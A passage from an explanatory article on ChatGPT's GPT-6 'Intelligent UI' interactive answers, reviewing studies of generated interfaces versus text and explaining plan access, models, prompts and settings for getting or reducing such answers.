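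It isn't clear why the lead shrank so much, because the questions and the model both changed, and participants were now judging answers to their own questions. The original questions may have favoured interfaces, since half of them described interactive tasks, such as visualising a company's sales data.

Preferences also varied by subject. In the main test, raters preferred the interface in 93.8% of comparisons on data analysis but only 50.0% on advanced AI and machine learning, where a linear explanation may suit the mathematics better. They preferred the interface more often for detailed questions (80%) than for short ones (73%).

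Preferences also varied from person to person. Of the 76 people who brought their own questions, 30.3% preferred the interface at least four times out of five, and 18.4% preferred text that often. For the rest, the preference depended on the question.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests. They can build better interfaces but also write better text, so it's hard to say whether the percentages would be higher or lower today.

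Both systems also built an interface for every question, while GPT-6 can choose between an interface and text. An assistant that gave people an interface for the 193 questions where they preferred one, and text for the other 156, would have done much better than one that always used the same format. Intelligent UI could therefore be more popular than these systems were if GPT-6 chooses the format well.

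### What a preference leaves out

Google's raters saw finished pages without having to wait for them, and the researchers say their results ignore generation time. Someone who would choose the finished page might give up after waiting 40 seconds for it. With the invented figures from the earlier break-even calculation, an interface that takes 90 extra seconds instead of 12 breaks even only after five changes (90/18 = 5).

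This matters less if the interface appears quickly, and Pathak's bill splitter took only a couple of seconds. But that was one fairly simple tool, and OpenAI hasn't published typical times for larger ones.

Raters may also be rewarding the presentation. On the LMArena questions, they preferred formatted text to plain text by 81.1% to 1.1%, a bigger margin than the generated pages had over formatted text. This preference makes sense because headings and lists help people find things, but neither kind of text has any controls, so an answer can be strongly preferred without being interactive.

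Chen and colleagues asked raters about visual appeal and efficiency separately. Raters preferred the interfaces to GPT-4o's text by 80% to 13% on visual appeal, but by only 54% to 41% on how efficiently users could reach their goals. The efficiency ratings were impressions, since nobody timed the raters or checked whether they had reached a goal.

Some raters found the interfaces more professional and credible even when they said both versions answered the question "reasonably well". When a person makes a tidy layout, it can suggest that they also took care over the facts, but a model can produce one without checking anything.

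### Completing tasks

A stricter test is whether the task gets done. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), from researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, covers tasks such as booking flights and shopping. One AI agent looks up the available options, a second builds an interface for the choices still open, and then the first carries out the order. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

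The researchers compared this system with smolagents, which uses text, on 300 tasks with nine models. With the generated interface, the agents succeeded at least once in three tries on an average of 44.7% of tasks, compared with 40.2% for smolagents. Much of the gain came from one model, gpt-oss-120b, which rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Without it, the average gain falls from about 4.5 percentage points to 2.8.

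The users in this test were simulated, so the result doesn't show how people would have coped, but it does show how interfaces fail. Of the failures the researchers analysed across four models, 52% involved unsuccessful use of the interface. In one case the task required several selections but the control accepted only one, whereas in text a user can always type "both of those".

The researchers also found that a polished look could hide faults when they trained a small model to build the interfaces. An AI judge scored each attempt from its code and a description of the rendered page, and it could give high marks to a plausible interface whose controls didn't submit the user's choices. They compared its scores with what happened when the simulated user tried to finish the task, then rewrote the scoring rules. Human raters who look at a page without using it could make the same mistake.

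*When Interfaces Speak* also includes a test with people. Reviewers saw either an interface or a text version of the same task, and the interfaces cut the average number of exchanges with the system from 3.4 to 1.2. But the researchers used only tasks for which the interface had already worked in all three simulated sessions, so the result is close to a best case. Fewer exchanges also don't necessarily save time, because a form with five fields can take as long to fill in as five short replies.

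Studies that timed people had mixed results. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical interface for industrial decisions, and neither was reliably more accurate. The chatbot saved time on direct requests, but this advantage shrank when people had to combine more information. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a smaller study with 20 participants, people were significantly faster with the chatbot on two of four tasks, with no significant difference on the other two.

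A graphical interface can therefore be slower than a conversation. But the interfaces in those two studies were general-purpose, and people had to find the relevant part themselves. An interface that a model builds for one question could leave out everything else, which should save some of that time.

Visual help did save time in two other experiments. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes DOMSteer, a system that guides people inside the software they are using instead of in a separate chat. People finished in 182 seconds on average with DOMSteer, compared with 242 seconds with a chat assistant. All of them completed the tasks correctly with DOMSteer, compared with 91.7% with the chat assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

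In *VizPilot* (2026), people used either interactive guidance or detailed text descriptions to understand complicated charts. They got almost the same number of questions right, 3.75 on average with the guidance and 3.62 with the text, but were significantly faster with the guidance. The text had the information they needed, but it took them longer to match it to the chart.

The measured benefit is mostly speed, and it depends on the task. None of these experiments gives much reason to expect more accurate decisions.

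### Learning

People are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of three ways of studying cell division from a biology textbook, then gave them a ten-question test.

| Study method | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that mixed text with pictures from the textbook | 7.24 |
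| Search tool that highlighted passages and pictures in the textbook | 6.77 |
| Chatbot that answered only in text | 6.55 |

The participants found the text chatbot more engaging and easier to use than the search tool, yet they scored lowest with it. Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant, so the search tool may not be better than the text chatbot. But the participants' enjoyment of the text chatbot didn't lead to higher scores.

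The result is encouraging for answers that include diagrams. It is weaker evidence about sliders, because the pictures didn't move or respond. The test also favored pictures, since seven of its ten questions were visual.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*. They gave 43 people the same facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text adventure game. The game players rated their learning at 3.30 out of 5, lower than the essay readers' 4.07, but a day later they averaged 2.60 correct answers out of five and the readers 2.07. The chatbot group averaged 2.93, the highest of the three.

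The differences in quiz scores weren't statistically significant, with only 14 or 15 people in each group. The game's players also spent an average of 13 minutes with the material, while the essay's readers could leave after three minutes or less. The extra time might explain the players' higher scores just as well as the format does.

Alavi and colleagues also found no meaningful link between quiz scores and how long people interacted or how many turns they took. If the same holds for Intelligent UI, OpenAI could count slider movements to measure how active people are, but not whether they understand compound interest.

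In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), eight people studied mathematical proofs with and without interactive help. They clearly preferred the interactive version and scored slightly higher on quizzes with it (80.0% versus 77.5%), but a score difference that small among eight people could easily be chance.

There is an older and stronger case for interactive learning. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites research in science and mathematics in which students learned more from a model they could manipulate than from a static one. With the adjustable gears from earlier, for example, a student can immediately test what they thought would happen.

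But people designed many of those simulations by hand, and a teacher or researcher could correct them before students used them. A student may open a GPT-6 simulation that no person has tested. Hand-made lessons don't always work either. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment that compared four interactive lessons with PDFs of the same material and with no lesson at all. Interactive exploration improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On the fourth topic, language models, scores fell in every group, including the one with no lesson, so the test may have been part of the problem.

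### Noticing a wrong answer

An interactive answer could do the most damage if its controls make people trust a wrong result. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like answer may increase trust even when it contains false information. A calculator that responds smoothly to every tap feels as though it works, even if its formula is wrong.

Research with charts supports the concern. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study done before GPT-6, researchers watched beginners make charts with ChatGPT. Eight participants said they trusted the charts because the charts looked clear, even when there were flaws they hadn't recognised. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though that person's charts had 2.4 design flaws on average. Participants who noticed a flaw often couldn't fix it. One asked for a small change to make a chart easier to read, and the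 change ruined the whole chart.

Users of other well-designed tools can also check too little. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) covers a tool that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires them to confirm its work at certain points. The 63 participants rated its usability positively. After a short session, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries without further checks at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study shows that requiring confirmation doesn't guarantee that users will be sceptical, but it doesn't show that the pleasant design caused their trust or that the summaries were wrong.

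The best reply is that people can test an interactive answer, while a paragraph gives them a single result to accept or doubt. Suppose someone asks what it costs to heat their flat, and ChatGPT writes that it costs about $140 a month at 21°C, which sounds plausible. If ChatGPT builds a calculator instead, and the cost rises to $155 when the user turns the temperature down to 18°C, something is obviously wrong. The user can see this without knowing the formula, because they know a cooler flat should cost less to heat.

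Moving the slider can expose some errors but not others. If the calculator uses an old energy price, every result might be 20% too low, but the cost would still fall when the temperature does. Moving the slider would then make the tool look more trustworthy without exposing the mistake. To find it, the user would have to compare a result with an actual bill, which they could do just as easily with the figure in the paragraph.

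People also need some idea of what to expect when they explore, as in the checks described earlier. A user who drags the slider just to see what happens may accept $155 as a fact about heating.

The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. Research on simulations suggests that people understand a system better when they can change its inputs, which should help them spot results that make no sense. But nobody seems to have tested whether people are more likely to catch an error in a generated calculator than the same error in a text answer. The studies of charts and literature reviews are more direct evidence of misplaced or unchecked trust, though neither included a text answer for comparison. So far, there is somewhat better evidence that interfaces hide mistakes than that they reveal them.

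### Pressure on simple apps

Generated tools could replace some software even if they aren't better. Dai Kun, the Forrester analyst, told Huxiu that Intelligent UI will put pressure on many lightweight subscription services, along with products that mainly put a fixed interface on another company's AI model. Huxiu gives the example of Jasper AI, a marketing-text company once valued at $1.5 billion, which came under pressure to cut staff even before Intelligent UI, as ChatGPT took over some of its functions. The charting features of products such as Julius AI may now face similar competition.

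Dai doesn't expect all such software to disappear, and Yan says business software still needs specialist knowledge and data. For example, GPT-6 can draw a form for approving expenses, but the form doesn't contain a company's accounts or its rules on who may approve what. Huxiu also lists complex processes and legal compliance as things a model can't easily replace.

A tip calculator app has none of these protections. People may stop using it because ChatGPT is already open on their phone, so falling downloads wouldn't prove that ChatGPT's version is more accurate. A coffee app that keeps years of tasting notes is less likely to be replaced, at least while the journal in a tool like Pathak's lasts only for one session.

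## How to get interactive answers and how to reduce them

Users don't have to switch anything on to get interactive answers, such as a tip calculator. Intelligent UI comes with GPT-6 in the Chat tab, but not every plan, model and thinking level supports it. The thinking level sets how much ChatGPT reasons before it answers.

### Access by plan, model and level

| Plan | Model in Chat | Levels with Intelligent UI | Extra condition |
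|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna at launch; OpenAI's pages now disagree | Instant; unclear for Think, the option for harder questions | None |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High | None |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High | None |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High | The workspace (the organisation's shared account) needs access to GPT-6 |
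| Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High | Administrators must allow GPT-6 Sol |
| Edu | Unclear | Unclear | Administrators control access to models |

Edu is unclear because, as Digital Matters noticed, OpenAI left that plan out of its launch notes.

The Pro plan includes Intelligent UI at every thinking level except the one also called Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. A subscriber who wants both Astra's reasoning and an interactive tool could ask the question at the Pro level, then switch to Extra High in the same conversation and ask for a calculator based on the answer. OpenAI doesn't describe this method, but it should work if the second model can read the first one's answer.

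The model menu lists GPT-6 Sol as "GPT-6" or "Latest", but it lists the older GPT-5.6 Sol by its full name. Someone who has read that Sol produces the interactive answers could easily pick the older model by mistake. OpenAI also doesn't switch people off GPT-5.6 Sol when it updates the menu, so someone who chose it in the summer may still be using it.

ChatGPT can also switch models automatically. According to OpenAI, a user who reaches a thinking limit may continue with "another available model". When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 at Medium. A switch like this is a likely reason if interactive answers stop partway through a week of heavy use.

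Intelligent UI works on the web and in supported, up-to-date apps, but not in the older desktop apps. It has no quota of its own, but other limits still apply. For example, Free and Go users have unlimited everyday text chats, but uploading a spreadsheet to make a chart would count towards their file upload limit. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning even when the user has chosen Instant, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the reasoning allowance. Users can manage the added reasoning with the "Higher intelligence" setting, under Settings > General.

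### Which model free users have

OpenAI has published conflicting information about which model free users get. In its October 7 release note, OpenAI wrote that Free and Go use GPT-6 Luna. A Chinese launch report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), gives the same division between Luna and Sol. But in the late-November version of its help article on GPT-6, OpenAI wrote that Free and Go users "receive GPT-5.6 Luna", and that Think uses it as well. The same article describes Intelligent UI as a feature of GPT-6, so free users wouldn't get it if they really had GPT-5.6 Luna.

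OpenAI most likely forgot to update part of the article. It describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default for free users, which sounds like text from an earlier rollout. OpenAI had added instructions about GPT-6.2 for paying users and could have missed the paragraphs about everyone else. Its release notes for the rest of October don't mention moving free users back to an older model. Still, the help article is the newer source, so a later change or an unfinished rollout is possible.

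OpenAI's Business article lists GPT-6 Luna as unavailable to select in ordinary conversations, which only means that Business users can't pick it from the menu. Free users could still get it as their default, so the article doesn't necessarily add a third version.

A free user can check for Intelligent UI without knowing the model's name by asking ChatGPT for a bill splitter to use in the chat. If a working one appears as part of the answer, they have the feature. A preview attached to a block of code is weaker evidence, as is a chart or a quiz, since ChatGPT could make charts and quizzes before GPT-6.

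### What GPT-6.2 changed

OpenAI began moving Chat to GPT-6.2 in late November. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) describes a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for Chat that is better at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. This might make it follow requests like "no charts" more reliably, though OpenAI hasn't published a test of that.

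In the new menu, "Latest" now means GPT-6.2 for whichever levels from Instant through Extra High a user's plan includes. The Pro level still uses GPT-6 Pro, and there is no GPT-6.2 Pro. The "6 Pro" option disappears from the menu while GPT-6.2 is selected, so subscribers who want it have to select Latest > 6 Pro. Enterprise users may keep the older menu for a while.

OpenAI's help article still describes Intelligent UI as part of "GPT-6 in Chat" and doesn't mention GPT-6.2 in that passage. The feature almost certainly carries over, since OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 as an update to GPT-6 and would be unlikely to remove the feature from its default paid model unannounced seven weeks after launch.

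### Asking for a tool, a table or text

OpenAI says users can ask for a tool, but it doesn't publish wording that guarantees a particular format, so the prompts below are suggestions. Each column shows three ways to ask about the same subject.

| Format | Train pass or car | Time zones |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | "Build a calculator I can use in this chat. Compare a $180 monthly train pass with driving. Let me change the number of days, the fuel cost per day and the parking cost per day." | "Make a tool in this chat where I choose a date and a time in London and see the time in Chicago and Tokyo." |
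| A static table | "Compare a $180 monthly train pass with driving at $12 a day, for 10, 15 and 20 days. One table, no controls." | "Make a table of each hour from 9:00 to 17:00 in London in January, with the times in Chicago and Tokyo. No controls." |
| Text only | "A monthly train pass costs $180 and driving costs $12 a day. When is the pass cheaper? Two sentences, no table or chart." | "When it's 9:00 in London in January, what time is it in Chicago and Tokyo? One sentence, no clocks or map." |

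The prompts for tools name the values the user wants to change. "Make it interactive" doesn't specify them, so GPT-6 might build a calculator with a slider for fuel but a fixed price for parking. The time zone prompt asks for a date because places change their clocks on different days, and Tokyo doesn't change its clocks at all.

The words "in this chat" are included because TechRadar's Caddy asked for a new version of Snake and got the code first. A prompt that includes "app" or "program" could reasonably be a request for code or for a working app in the chat.

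Supplying the values helps produce a static table. In this example, driving costs $120 for 10 days, $180 for 15 and $240 for 20. Someone who always commutes 20 days a month has nothing to adjust. The text prompt produces the same information as a sentence, stating that driving and the pass cost the same at 15 days and that the pass is cheaper from the 16th.

"Keep it simple" is a weak way to ask for text, because a panel with two buttons is also simple. It's better to give a length and name the elements to leave out. A user who asks only for "plain text" may still get headings and bullet points, which many people would consider plain.

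The user can ask for a text version of an interactive answer in the same conversation. It is safer to retype any numbers entered in the interactive answer, because ChatGPT may not have passed them to the model. Digital Matters, citing OpenAI's help article on Intelligent UI, reports that entries don't carry over to a new chat, though a checklist can keep its ticks when the user refreshes the same chat.

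A preference for text may not carry over to other chats. OpenAI says that changes to a conversation's appearance apply only to that conversation, but it doesn't say whether "appearance" includes the choice between text and an interactive element such as a calculator.

Users can put a lasting preference, such as "Answer in plain text unless I ask for a chart or a tool," in custom instructions, which ChatGPT is supposed to follow in every conversation. ChatGPT also has a "Characteristics" setting that adjusts formatting, along with warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. OpenAI's help article on GPT-6 doesn't explain how either setting affects Intelligent UI.

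Custom instructions may not be enough. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Add Global On/Off Toggles for Canvas and Writing Blocks*, a user says they told ChatGPT in both custom instructions and memory not to use canvas or writing blocks unless asked, but it kept using them, especially for fiction and other long pieces of writing. This is one person's experience with different features, but it involves the same conflict between a user's standing preference and the format the model selects for the current task. Repeating the preference in each prompt is tedious but probably more reliable.

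### The "Layout and visuals" setting

On the web, users can reduce visual elements by turning off "Layout and visuals" in Settings. OpenAI warns that some may still appear and that the setting doesn't bring back a "classic or text-only mode".

OpenAI doesn't list which elements the setting leaves in place. The setting might remove decorative pictures but keep a calculator that the user asked for, or it might only make layouts plainer. OpenAI gives instructions only for the web, so it's also unclear whether the setting affects answers on the same person's phone. A user can check by asking the same question several times on each device, since GPT-6 may choose different formats for identical questions.

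The setting is easy to confuse with the general display settings described in OpenAI's *Updating your visual experience on ChatGPT*. Choosing a black accent and increased contrast there doesn't stop GPT-6 from drawing a map.

People want fewer visual elements for different reasons, and a partial switch doesn't help them all equally. The forum user who disliked canvas wanted everything to stay in the normal chat and asked for separate account-wide switches. Another post, *Add a setting to disable Writing Blocks*, reports that writing blocks slowed ChatGPT down in desktop browsers, particularly Chrome, and that the problem got worse as the conversation grew. Having fewer charts may be enough for a reader who finds them distracting, but someone whose browser is struggling needs to know that the heavy elements are gone, which "Layout and visuals" doesn't guarantee.

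In the first post, the user asks for a canvas switch, while in the second, the user mentions one that already exists. The switch may not have been available to both users, or the first user may not have found it.

Earlier, in December 2025, paying users complained that ChatGPT was suggesting apps, such as Peloton's, in unrelated conversations. OpenAI denied that the suggestions were advertisements, though they looked like advertisements to the users who got them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, admitted that the company had fallen short. He said it had turned the suggestions off while it worked to make them more precise, and was looking at controls to let people reduce or disable them.

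An unwanted calculator is less suspicious than an unwanted Peloton link because it doesn't promote another company, but both give the user something extra to deal with. OpenAI could remove the app suggestions without damaging the answers around them. Removing Intelligent UI's visual elements is harder because a chart may be the answer, which could be why the setting only reduces them.

A switch for each account that turns all interactive answers on or off would still be reasonable. People who want more of them, like zitongzhang098, who asked for the workout card, could leave it on. With the switch off, GPT-6 would have to write a text answer from the start, since hiding a finished chart would leave a gap in the explanation.

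Organisations have even less control over the format. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says administrators can turn off access to GPT-6 Sol, but this removes the model along with the interactive answers. Digital Matters found no separate administrator switch for Intelligent UI, so a company that wants GPT-6 with fewer charts has to ask each employee to change the setting on the web.

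### If no interactive answers appear

The quickest check is to ask for something that clearly needs controls, such as "Make a bill splitter for four people that I can use in this chat." If it works, nothing is wrong, and GPT-6 had probably decided that the earlier questions only needed text. If it doesn't, the cause is probably one of these:

1. The plan. Paid plans other than Edu should have access, though OpenAI released the feature gradually. On Free and Go, OpenAI's conflicting pages make it harder to tell whether something is wrong.
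2. The model. Choose "Latest" or "GPT-6", not GPT-5.6 Sol. The menu is in the message box on the web and at the top of the conversation on a phone. Work and Codex have their own models, so make sure the conversation is in Chat.
3. The thinking level. Any level from Instant through Extra High will do, but Pro won't.
4. The app. Update it, or try the same prompt on the web. While there, check that "Layout and visuals" is on.
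5. Workspace permission. In an Enterprise or Edu workspace, an administrator can open Admin console > Models > Test and search for the person by name or email. The result lists the models that person can use and the roles and settings responsible. Running the test doesn't change anyone's access, so the administrator still has to correct the setting afterwards.
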